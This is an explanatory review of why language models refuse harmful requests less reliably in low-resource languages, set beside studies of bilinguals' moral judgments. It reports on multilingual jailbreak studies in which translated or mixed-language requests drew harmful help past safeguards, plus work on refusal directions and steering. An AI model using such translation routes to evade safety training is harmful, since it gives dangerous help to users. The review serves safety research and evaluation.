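# Weaker harm recognition in non-dominant languages: language models and bilingual people

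## What could go wrong between a harmful request and a response in another language?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can respond in dozens of languages, but their safety training works better in some than in others. A model that declines a dangerous request in English will sometimes answer it when it is written in a language with little text online. Psychologists have found a loosely similar pattern in bilingual people, who tend to react less strongly to emotional or morally troubling material in a language they learned later in life.

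Most chatbots decline a request in English for instructions that would help someone injure other people, but in Swahili the outcome depends heavily on the model. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small open models from 2024 on 572 harmful requests in Swahili. Google's Gemma-2-9B refused 86.2% of them, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 38.6% and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B 22.9%. In ten widely written languages, including English, the same models' average refusal rates were between 83.5% and 94.5%. However, in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

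In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) asked native speakers of Spanish and of English to imagine standing on a footbridge while a train bears down on five people. Pushing a heavy man off the bridge would stop the train but kill him. When participants read the dilemma in their native language, 18% chose to push him, compared with 44% when they read it in a foreign language.

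### How models and people come by their languages

In pretraining, the first of two main stages in building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Much of that text comes from the web, so its mix of languages roughly follows the web's. English is the language of 49.7% of websites whose language is known, according to W3Techs' *Usage of content languages broken down by top level domains*. Because developers rarely publish their exact mix, Aziz and colleagues estimate it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They count a language as high-resource if it supplies more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource if it supplies between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below that.

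Swahili falls in the lowest band, although *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (Oketch, Lalor and Abbasi, 2025) puts its speakers at more than 200 million. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) instead treats Swahili as mid-resource, because researchers have built more datasets for it than for Hausa.

Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text, harmful or not. Developers then use example answers and ratings to train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. This stage also relies on English. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that developers had designed most methods and tests for high-resource languages, especially English. This is partly because native speakers are costly to recruit for the unpleasant work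 of producing this data. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) also point out in *How I Aligned Your Model* that a well-aligned model is likely to refuse to translate harmful prompts for a training set. For Swahili and Hausa, Onuoha and colleagues found no native-language safety data on self-harm or sexual content.

A language can therefore be scarce in either stage of training. A model may have processed enough Swahili to answer a question about farming, while its safety training contained almost no Swahili refusals. Whether it refuses a harmful request in Swahili then depends on how well its training on English refusals carries over. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 European languages and found that refusals did not carry over reliably, with small models doing worse than large ones.

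For people, the order in which they learn languages matters, as well as how much of each they learn. The participants in the first experiment by Costa and colleagues had started learning their foreign language at age 14 on average and had not spoken it at home as children. Pretraining ordinarily mixes languages together rather than starting with one, so a model's non-dominant language is one with relatively little training data.

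### What counts as a refusal

A model's refusal rate on harmful requests means little without its refusal rate on harmless ones. In Yoruba, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of the harmful requests that Aziz and colleagues tried, nearly twice its rate in Swahili. But it also refused 39.8% of the harmless requests in Yoruba, so its refusals barely depended on whether a request was harmful. In Swahili, it refused only 9.0% of harmless requests.

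A response can also be harmless without being a refusal, because a garbled or irrelevant reply is no use to an attacker. A careless evaluator would count such a reply as safe behaviour.

### Measuring harm inside a model

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone where the process broke down, so they also look at a model's internal computations. A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, usually several thousand, called the activation. Researchers can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number.

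A direction in that space is a line along which activations can differ. To find the harmfulness direction, researchers run many harmful and many harmless requests through the model, record the activation at the last token of each, and average each group. They subtract the harmless average, $\mu_N$, from the harmful average, $\mu_H$, and divide by the length of the result:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}$$

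*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) explains that the length this division removes measures how far apart the two averages are.

The harmfulness score of a new request $x$ is how far its activation $h(x)$ lies along the direction. To compute it, one multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in $v$ and adds up the products:

$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

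Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (5, 3) and a harmless average of (2, −1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A request with the activation (4, 2) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0, which is closer to the harmful average's score of 5.4 than to the harmless average's score of 0.4.

Aziz and colleagues built their direction using averages from ten high-resource languages, then scored Swahili requests along it. If the scores separate harmful from harmless requests, the model represents harm in Swahili at least partly as it does in English or German, which a direction fitted to Swahili alone could not show.

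The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the usual measure of how well scores separate two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on how the scores rank, so it stays the same if they all drop by the same amount, but refusal may depend on how high they are. Suppose three harmful requests score 5, 4 and 2, and three harmless ones score 3, 1 and 0. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89. Subtracting 3 from all six scores leaves the AUC at 0.89, but a model that refuses only requests scoring above 3.5 would refuse two of the harmful ones before the shift and none after it.

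A high AUC also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. To test that, researchers steer the model. While it runs, they add a multiple of $v$ to the activation, or remove the part of the activation that lies along $v$, and measure how refusals change. When Aziz and colleagues removed their direction at a middle layer, refusal of harmful requests in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

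This kind of result is ambiguous. In English, the harmful requests are mostly the ones the model is about to refuse, so the two averages differ in both harm and the coming refusal. Some studies therefore treat the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction as the same, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues distinguish them in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Steering along their harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the two directions in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS have a cosine of only 0.16, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

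### Four candidate explanations

Aziz and colleagues observe that a model may fail to recognise a request as harmful, or may recognise it and still not refuse, and that these two failures look identical from outside. Each can happen in two ways, so there are four places where the process can fail.

The simplest possibility is that the model does not understand what the user wants, in which case it should do just as badly on harmless requests in the same language. This is plausible for small models. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. A model can also understand the topic but miss the one word that makes the request dangerous. Sometimes the translator loses that word, so the model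 is not at fault. Zhang and colleagues traced some of their most extreme differences between languages to severe mistranslations.

Alternatively, the model may process the request correctly but not connect it to a concept of harm that it acquired mostly from English. Harmful and harmless requests would then get equally competent answers. Consistent with this, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, reports that Qwen2.5-14B's activations for harmful and harmless requests overlapped heavily in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba, and that adding the English refusal direction cut compliance with harmful requests in Bashkir only from 88% to 41%. Incomprehension would explain the overlap alone equally well, so this explanation needs a separate check that the model understood the request.

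One possibility is that the harm signal is weak, as in the AUC example after the subtraction. Harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, but below the level that triggers refusal in English. If this is right, the harmful requests a model answers should be those with the lowest scores, and a small push along the harmfulness direction should be enough to restore refusal.

Finally, the harm signal may be adequate, but the later computation that turns it into a refusal may fail. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, argue that this happens in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. The components most closely tied to harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle of the network, but hardly at all in the final layer, where the refusal forms.

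| Explanation | Harmless requests | Internal measurements | Harmful answer | Repair that should work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomprehension | Confused or irrelevant answers here too | Activation unlike that of the English version; AUC falls towards 0.5 | Muddled, often useless | More training text in the language |
| Missing link to harm | Good answers | Content matches the English version, but AUC is near 0.5 | Competent | Training on harmful and harmless examples in the language |
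| Weak harm signal | Good answers | High AUC; harmful requests score lower than in English | Competent | A lower threshold, or a push along the harmfulness direction |
| Failed step to refusal | Good answers | High AUC; scores as high as those of requests refused in English | Competent | Changes to the refusal step itself, or training on refusals in the language |

The last column is the least decisive. Translating every request into English before the model answers should help under all four explanations if the translation is good, so its success would be only weak evidence about the cause. Steering can also mislead, since a strong enough intervention may compensate for a later fault. Kompella and Mahajan place the failure after detection, yet when they added the harmfulness direction at every step of generation, Sarvam-30B refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in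 Indian languages. The distance between the harmful and harmless averages was also greater in English (37.4, against 22 to 25 in the Indian languages), so a weak signal remains possible in the same model.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and how much each contributes can vary by model. A single failure rate doesn't separate them. Several measurements on the same request give much better evidence: whether the model can restate it, how the request scores for harm, and whether the model refuses it.

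### The human counterparts

The footbridge result has a similar set of proposed explanations. One is poor comprehension, since a reader struggling with the text may miss a detail or choose more or less at random. Another is that people learn rules such as the ban on killing largely in childhood and in their first language, so the rules may come to mind less readily in a language learned later. Costa and colleagues tested a related idea, that a language brings with it the norms of the societies that speak it. They favour the explanation that a foreign language stirs weaker feelings, so people are less repelled by the thought of pushing the man and give more weight to the number of lives saved.

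These explanations look like a strained match for the machine ones in places, even if reduced access to norms is paired with a missing link to harm, and reduced emotion with a weak harm signal. A harmfulness score is a position along a line, and a low score isn't evidence of a faint feeling. The footbridge dilemma also gives people a reason to do harm, so someone may push because they care more about the five, because they are less averse to killing the one, or both. A request for dangerous instructions involves no one to save, and the nearest counterweight is the model's training to be helpful. A failure to move from recognizing harm to refusing has no obvious human counterpart, unless people judge the push to be wrong and choose it anyway. Experiments would have to test whether the human and machine explanations correspond. A shared drop in resistance to harm can't settle this, because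 quite different mechanisms could produce it.

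## Are models less safe in low-resource languages?

Early tests suggested that models were much less safe in low-resource languages. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang, Pan and Bing, 2024) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages ranging from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese. A jailbreak is any method of getting a model to give help that its safety training should prevent. Models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, according to a review by Lemofouet and colleagues. A second test set, XSafety (Wang and colleagues, 2024), has about 28,000 prompts across ten languages and also showed weaker safety outside English.

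Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) collect several starker early results in *Position*. In a 2023 study by Yong, Menghini and Bach, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests in English but to more than half in Zulu. The rate approached 80% when the study counted every request that got a harmful answer in at least one of several low-resource languages. This combined rate is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker could get, but it overstates the failure rate in any single language. Shen and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's rate of harmful output was 1% in English, 28% in Kamba, 32% in Hausa, 34% in Javanese and 38% in Igbo.

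Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, and later measurements are mostly lower and much less uniform.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

A model may have a high failure rate in Swahili because its safeguards are easy to bypass in any language, because Swahili is hard for every model, or because a few of the Swahili requests cause unusual trouble. A raw failure rate combines these causes. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford tried to separate them using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the models are the pupils, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe response counts as a right answer.

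The researchers ran MultiJail on 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most were the companies' smaller and cheaper models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested each model at up to four randomness settings, which control how freely it departs from its most likely wording, for a total of 61 configurations. They collected ten responses to every prompt in each configuration, or about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored each response from 1 (step-by-step help) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe. They excluded the 0.7% of responses that were missing or incoherent.

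For request $i$, model configuration $j$ and language $L$, their formula is:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The terms in the first pair of round brackets describe the model. Its robustness, $\theta_j$, is its general tendency to respond safely, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts this for a language in which that model does better or worse than its English baseline. The terms in the second pair describe the difficulty of the task. Prompt hardness, $\beta_i$, is how hard the request is to handle safely in English. Language difficulty, $\gamma_L$, is how much harder the language makes requests in general, for all models. The prompt-specific gap, $\tau_{iL}$, is the extra difficulty of this request in this language that the other terms don't account for.

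The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between robustness and difficulty into a probability, so that a difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The multiplier $\alpha_i$ is larger for requests that separate robust models from weak ones more sharply.

For a model with a robustness of 1 and an easy request with a hardness of −1, the difference in English is 2. With $\alpha_i$ equal to 1, the model responds safely 88% of the time. If Swahili makes every request 0.3 harder and this model is 0.2 weaker in Swahili, the difference falls to 1.5 and the safe rate to 82%. If this request also has a gap of 2 in Swahili, the difference falls to −0.5 and the safe rate to 38%.

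A language in which every request has a small gap looks the same in the data as a language that is hard overall, so many combinations of these terms would fit equally well. Zhang and colleagues therefore fixed the three language terms at zero in English. They also held the gap close to zero for the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages, and assumed that most other gaps were small unless the data showed otherwise.

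None of the terms matches one of the four explanations for a failure. A large gap means only that a request fails unexpectedly often in some language. This could happen because the model missed the point of the request, the harm signal was weak, or the translator changed the meaning.

The formula gives each model one robustness score for all kinds of harm, which makes sense only if a model that refuses one kind tends to refuse the others. A factor analysis supported this assumption for MultiJail, where the strongest common factor was 7.4 times as large as the next. On XSafety the ratio was 3.3, barely above the researchers' cutoff of 3.

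### Different companies, different patterns

Averaged over the ten languages, failure rates ran from 2.3% to 28.1%.

| Model family | Configurations | Failure rate on harmful requests | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |
| Gemini (Google) | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Grok (xAI) | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |

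The GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as the early studies would predict. Grok, by contrast, failed more often in English (22.0%) than in Javanese (15.4%), Swahili (14.7%) or Bengali (12.3%). The difference was largest in the versions that answer without first reasoning in writing, which failed 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. In the reasoning versions, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%.

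Of the 22 configurations that were least safe in English, 16 are four Grok models at four settings each, so the 22 are not independent cases. Counting each model once gives 6 of 16 models, about the same proportion. The result also changed little when the researchers refitted the formula with each of the other nine languages as the baseline, with between 19 and 22 configurations still least safe in English.

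On XSafety, the researchers again found 22 reversed configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. The reversal therefore occurs beyond MultiJail, but it isn't a fixed trait of one company's models. Zhang and colleagues haven't established its cause, though they suggest that companies may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

Grok might have looked safer in Bengali or Javanese only because it didn't understand the requests. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini check Grok's responses for signs of incomprehension, such as a request for a translation or an off-topic reply. It found such signs in 2.2% of the responses in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. The rate was highest in Javanese, at 4%. Excluding these responses changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. The researchers also read 300 pairs of responses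 from the reversed configurations, and typically found detailed help in English and a short refusal in the other language.

That rules out a complete failure to understand the requests as the main reason for the reversal, but not subtler misreadings, because the audit counted any response that engaged with the content as genuine. These failure rates also cover only harmful requests, so a model that refused more requests of every kind in Bengali would look safer there too.

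Across ten attempts at the same request, models were more likely to give a mixture of safe and unsafe responses in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, and were most consistent in English. The more robust models gave mixed responses more often than the weak ones, and Grok tended to fail consistently. A harm signal close to the level that triggers refusal would explain the mixed responses in these languages, but poor understanding of the request could also produce them. This inconsistency makes tests with one response per prompt less reliable in these languages, where testing is most needed.

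### Bad translations and unfamiliar concepts

After allowing for the general difficulty of each language, the study found that 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. This is the study's clearest sign of a low-resource penalty, although Bengali, also a low-resource language, falls within the lower range.

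Poor translation had only a small overall effect on the gap. The correlation between translation quality and the size of the gap was about −0.10, so translation quality accounts for about 1% of the variation (the correlation squared).

Individual bad translations could still widen the gap considerably. Native speakers rated 945 translated requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and judged 40 poor or unintelligible. The average gap was 0.58 for badly translated requests and 0.13 for good ones. A single request about stealing a car produced the largest gaps, including seven of the top fifteen. The Bengali version translated its key verb, "hot-wire", as "heat". The request also inflates the gap for theft, which is larger than for any other category of harm.

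For Swahili and Javanese, where gaps were most common, Zhang and colleagues had no native speakers and relied on automated measures of translation quality. Even in Bengali, these measures agreed only loosely with human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.29. Noise in a measure of quality tends to hide the effect of quality, so the figure of 1% is less certain for Swahili and Javanese. But in the three languages with human ratings, the link with translation quality was even weaker (−0.01).

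Some perfectly translated requests also had very large gaps. Native speakers looked at 30 of these and found a cultural mismatch in 12, while the other 18 remain unexplained. One of the 12 concerned an American Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Five of the 12 came across as less threatening, less specific or different in tone.

The gaps help predict failures. When the researchers hid a fifth of the data and used the formula to predict it, the AUC for telling safe responses from unsafe ones was 0.94 with the gaps and 0.89 without them. When they hid a whole language instead, the AUC was 0.875 with or without the gaps. The formula can therefore roughly predict how a model will do in an untested language, but not which requests will cause unusual trouble there.

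### Tests by governments and developers

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere ran the exercise jointly, and human annotators made the final decision on which responses were safe. They counted a response as acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

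Both models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, including Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of text online. Results were weakest on prompts that tried to manipulate the model. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the two models responded acceptably to these prompts only about half the time. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points on the same kind of harm, more than the typical difference between languages. The exercise used a single run per language and few annotators, so small differences between languages mean little.

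For the strongest commercial models, the evidence comes mainly from the developers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without standing instructions, the model responded harmlessly 94.7% of the time. In Anthropic's chat application, which adds safety instructions, it did so 99.5% of the time. The model refused none of the harmless requests in the first setting and 0.34% in the second, so it didn't achieve these rates by refusing indiscriminately.

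However, these figures pool all seven languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, a pooled failure rate of 5.3% could mean 5.3% in every language, or 3% in six of them and 19% in the seventh. According to a summary of Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, there were "minimal differences" between the same seven languages, but the model failed on more than a quarter of the harmful requests about illegal drugs (*Section 8*). For that model, the topic of a request seems to have mattered much more than its language.

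### Judges, laws and labels

Most studies use a language model as the judge because having people read thousands of responses in ten languages is expensive. The evidence is mixed on whether these judges are less reliable in low-resource languages. In the institutes' exercise, the automated judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in Swahili. Vij and colleagues found that the most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge often passed as acceptable. This error makes models look safer than they are, and the effect is larger in some languages than in others.

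Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with those of two human evaluators, using a measure of agreement in which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement averaged 0.96 in English, about 0.73 in Bengali, Chinese and Javanese, and 1 in Swahili. The Swahili score is weak evidence because there were only 30 responses per language and the Swahili verdicts relied on Google Translate. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised the measured failure rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration from 6.6% to 9.7%. Differences of two or three points between languages could therefore depend partly on which model was the judge.

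Translation can also change whether a request is harmful. One of the institutes' prompts, meant to test respect for copyright, was about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Cantonese team judged responses by Canadian law, under which the copyright had already expired. Even in English, some requests labelled harmful may not be, and a model that refuses them is still scored as safe. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, and native speakers pointed out one that seemed to ask only how to protect a credit card from criminals.

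Finally, studies use different lists of low-resource languages. Shen and colleagues' figures include Hausa, Igbo, Javanese and Kamba, while MultiJail's low-resource group is Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The institutes put Farsi in the same broad category as Swahili and Telugu. Averages over different lists can't be compared directly, especially as languages within a list can differ so much. For example, Bengali was Grok's safest language, while Javanese had the most prompt-specific gaps of any language.

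### Where the gap is firm

The evidence for a gap is strongest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for some small open models in particular languages, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in Swahili. In these cases the differences are tens of percentage points, far more than a change of judge or a few bad translations could produce. In the newer GPT models that Zhang and colleagues tested, Swahili and Javanese often still had the highest failure rates on MultiJail, but overall failure rates were only 4% to 7%, so the differences between languages were much smaller in absolute terms.

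The reversal is best supported for Grok on MultiJail, where English was 6 to 10 points worse than the low-resource languages even after correcting for incomprehension. It matters less for DeepSeek, because the overall failure rate was only about 3%. English had the highest failure rate across all 61 configurations, but this doesn't show that English is now the riskiest language in general, because Grok made up more than a quarter of the configurations and failed far more often than most of the others.

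For many languages there is little evidence. Of the 207 safety studies that Lucas and colleagues reviewed, only 18 meaningfully tested low-resource languages. Lemofouet and colleagues found few safety tests for African languages and note that most multilingual test sets are still translated from English, so they can miss local dangers. They cite a case in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, responding in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. They also note that mixing languages within a conversation is normal in much of Africa. In one study they reviewed, mixed-language prompts got past GPT-3.5's safeguards up to 67% of the time and GPT-4's up to 40%.

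Anthropic tested its models in seven languages, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa. Its high scores therefore can't show whether its models do better in Hausa and Igbo than GPT-4, which failed about a third of the time in those languages.

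## Do models fail because they do not understand the request?

A weak grasp of Hausa or Igbo does not seem enough to explain why a model answers harmful requests in those languages. A relevant, usable answer to a harmful request is evidence that the model understood much of the request. For example, a model can hardly give working instructions for picking a lock unless it has understood that the user wants to pick one. Poor comprehension should also worsen answers to harmless requests just as much.

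*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* reports that four commercial models from 2025 behaved differently in English and Igbo mainly when requests were harmful. Each request included a web address, and the model decided whether to fetch the page before answering. When asked only to summarise the page, the models fetched it about 95% of the time in both languages. When asked for help with something harmful, they fetched it 39.1% of the time in English and 73.3% in Igbo. But a request for a summary is easy to understand, so the harmless requests are a weak test of how well the models understand Igbo.

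A model can do well on harmless requests and still misunderstand harmful ones, because it may miss only the words that make a request dangerous. Suppose someone asks how to open a car without a key and without the owner noticing. A model that misses "without the owner noticing" will explain competently how to open the car, and the explanation will be just as useful to a thief.

Models are worse at spotting harm when it depends on context or common sense. In *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced the XSafety benchmark, ChatGPT did worst on text that never mentions violence but that common sense would connect with physical injury. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a study in which models acting as judges in 28 languages struggled with context-dependent harm such as microaggressions. However, many test requests state their purpose outright, and a model that does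 not understand the word for "bomb" will usually not understand the topic either.

### GPT-4's two problems

In the best-known early study, replies to prompts in lower-resource languages were both more often harmful and less often relevant. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, machine-translated harmful English prompts into higher- and lower-resource languages, then translated GPT-4's replies back into English. They also used GPT-4 to sort the replies into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant text, such as a repetition of the prompt. They reported that harmful output rose from 1% in high-resource languages to 35% in low-resource ones, while the share of relevant replies fell from nearly 100% to 80%. The per-language results for low-resource languages average closer to 30% and 74%.

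The harmful rate excludes irrelevant replies. In Igbo, 28 of every 100 replies were irrelevant. Of the other 72, 38% were harmful, which comes to about 27 harmful answers and 45 refusals. Misunderstanding explains the 28 irrelevant replies more easily than the 27 harmful ones, which were on topic.

GPT-4 could also read these languages fairly well. Belebele, introduced in *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023), tests reading with the same short passages and multiple-choice questions in 122 language variants. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) reports that on a machine-translated version, GPT-4 scored 96.1% in English, 82.2% in Zulu and 74.2% in Igbo. Yet in the 2023 study by Yong, Menghini and Bach, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests in Zulu. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but the 14-point drop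 in reading scores from English to Zulu seems too small to explain such a large drop in refusals.

Shen and colleagues trace both problems to a shortage of low-resource text in pretraining. Their evidence comes mainly from Llama 2, a much weaker model than GPT-4. Meta's chat version of the 7-billion-parameter model gave relevant replies to 90.8% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, up from 33.0% before chat training. In low-resource languages, the rate rose only from 24.8% to 36.8%. The researchers' own safety training with translated examples also helped little in those languages. Their explanation is convincing for a model this weak, because examples of refusals can't teach much in a language the model can barely process.

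### Reading scores and refusal rates

If poor comprehension were the main cause, models should refuse least often in the languages they understand worst. The table compares refusal rates from Aziz and colleagues with scores on two comprehension tests, Belebele and Global-MMLU, which both use questions with four options. Global-MMLU consists of translated exam questions on many academic subjects. The Belebele scores come from *AfriqueLLM* (2026) and are for Llama-3.1-8B before its chat training, so they are only a rough guide to the chat model.

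| Language | Llama: Belebele | Llama: Global-MMLU | Llama: harmful requests refused | Gemma-2-9B: Global-MMLU | Gemma-2-9B: harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.6% | – | 92.7% | – | 97.9% |
| Swahili | 53.2% | 34.5% | 38.6% | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| Amharic | 35.6% | 30.3% | 9.8% | 23.1% | 72.7% |
| Yoruba | 30.7% | 25.3% | 20.8% | 23.0% | 66.6% |

Llama's results loosely fit the comprehension explanation. It reads Swahili much worse than English and refuses far fewer harmful requests in Swahili, but it also refuses fewer in Amharic than in Yoruba, even though it reads Amharic slightly better. Gemma's results don't fit, because it scored below Llama in all three African languages and still refused much more. Some of its refusals in Yoruba were indiscriminate, since it also refused 30.4% of harmless requests in that language. In Swahili it refused only 1.0% of harmless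 requests, so it could evidently tell them from harmful ones, even though it scored barely above chance on Swahili exam questions.

These tests are therefore a poor measure of whether a model understands a one-sentence request. An exam question may require specialist knowledge, whereas a single familiar word can be enough to prompt a refusal. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) collected results on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in 14 African languages. The gap between English and the African languages depended heavily on the task. GPT-4.1's reading comprehension score was 73.9 in English and averaged 64.8 in the African languages, but its translation scores were 73.1 and 47.3. So a model may understand a request better than its clumsy reply suggests.

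*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found that models tended to give more unsafe responses in languages where their general accuracy was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.70 across ten languages. This doesn't show that misunderstanding causes the unsafe responses, because models usually also get little safety training in languages with little text online.

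The strongest current models understand some of these languages nearly as well as English. According to Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Claude Fable 5.2's Global-MMLU score in Yoruba is 98.5% of its English score, and in Swahili 99.2%. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the figures are 87.0% and 94.0%. If Fable 5.2 were much less safe in Yoruba, a general failure to understand the language would be unlikely to explain it. But the published safety results for the Fable models don't cover Yoruba or Swahili.

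### Checking whether the model understood

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested understanding more directly by having each model summarise the harmful requests in English and label them harmful or safe. GPT-4o then judged whether each summary had the right goal. The small open models mostly failed this test in the lower-resource languages, as described earlier, but the four commercial models correctly identified the goal of 73.5% of requests in Igbo and more than 90% in Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

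GPT-4o accepted summaries that softened the request, so a model could pass without noticing the harm. The models' harm labels help to check for this. When the small models recovered the goal of a request, they labelled it harmful 67.0% of the time in English and between 57.9% and 71.7% of the time in the four lower-resource languages. Models that understand the rest of a request don't seem to routinely lose the harmful cue, although they may lose it for some requests in Swahili and Haitian Creole.

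GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both became much less safe in Igbo, probably for different reasons. GPT-4.1 labelled 92.2% of the Igbo requests harmful, compared with 99.7% in English. Yet it fetched the page for 88.5% of them, nearly twice its English rate, and once it had the page, it gave harmful answers 69.8% of the time, up from 46.7% in English. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled only 67.2% of the Igbo requests harmful, down from 98.6% in English, so misunderstanding may explain more of its failures. Neither result is conclusive, because the labelling test included an instruction to look for harm, which an ordinary user doesn't give.

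Poor comprehension led the small models to give fewer harmful answers overall. After they had fetched a page, 64.3% of their answers were harmful in English, compared with 52.7% in the lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed near 25%, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. In the commercial models, harmful answers rose from 46.5% to 60.7% as refusals fell from 47.9% to 32.4%, and unusable answers rose by only two points.

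An on-topic answer can be weak evidence of understanding in this experiment. The small models gave harmful answers to 53.7% of the requests in lower-resource languages that they had failed to summarise correctly, excluding requests to copy protected text. The pages they fetched were in English and offered direct help with the harmful goal, so a model could repeat the content without knowing what the user wanted. A good answer is stronger evidence of understanding when the model has to supply the harmful content itself.

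In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) gave six models 400 openly harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers of each language scored a sample of the responses separately for harm and for signs of understanding.

| Model | Understood in Yoruba | Refused: English → Yoruba | Harmful: English → Yoruba |
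|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 47% → 1% | 18% → 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 69% → 55% | 13% → 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 38% → 0% | 16% → 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 21% → 0% | 34% → 11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8% | 34% → 1% | 13% → 1% |

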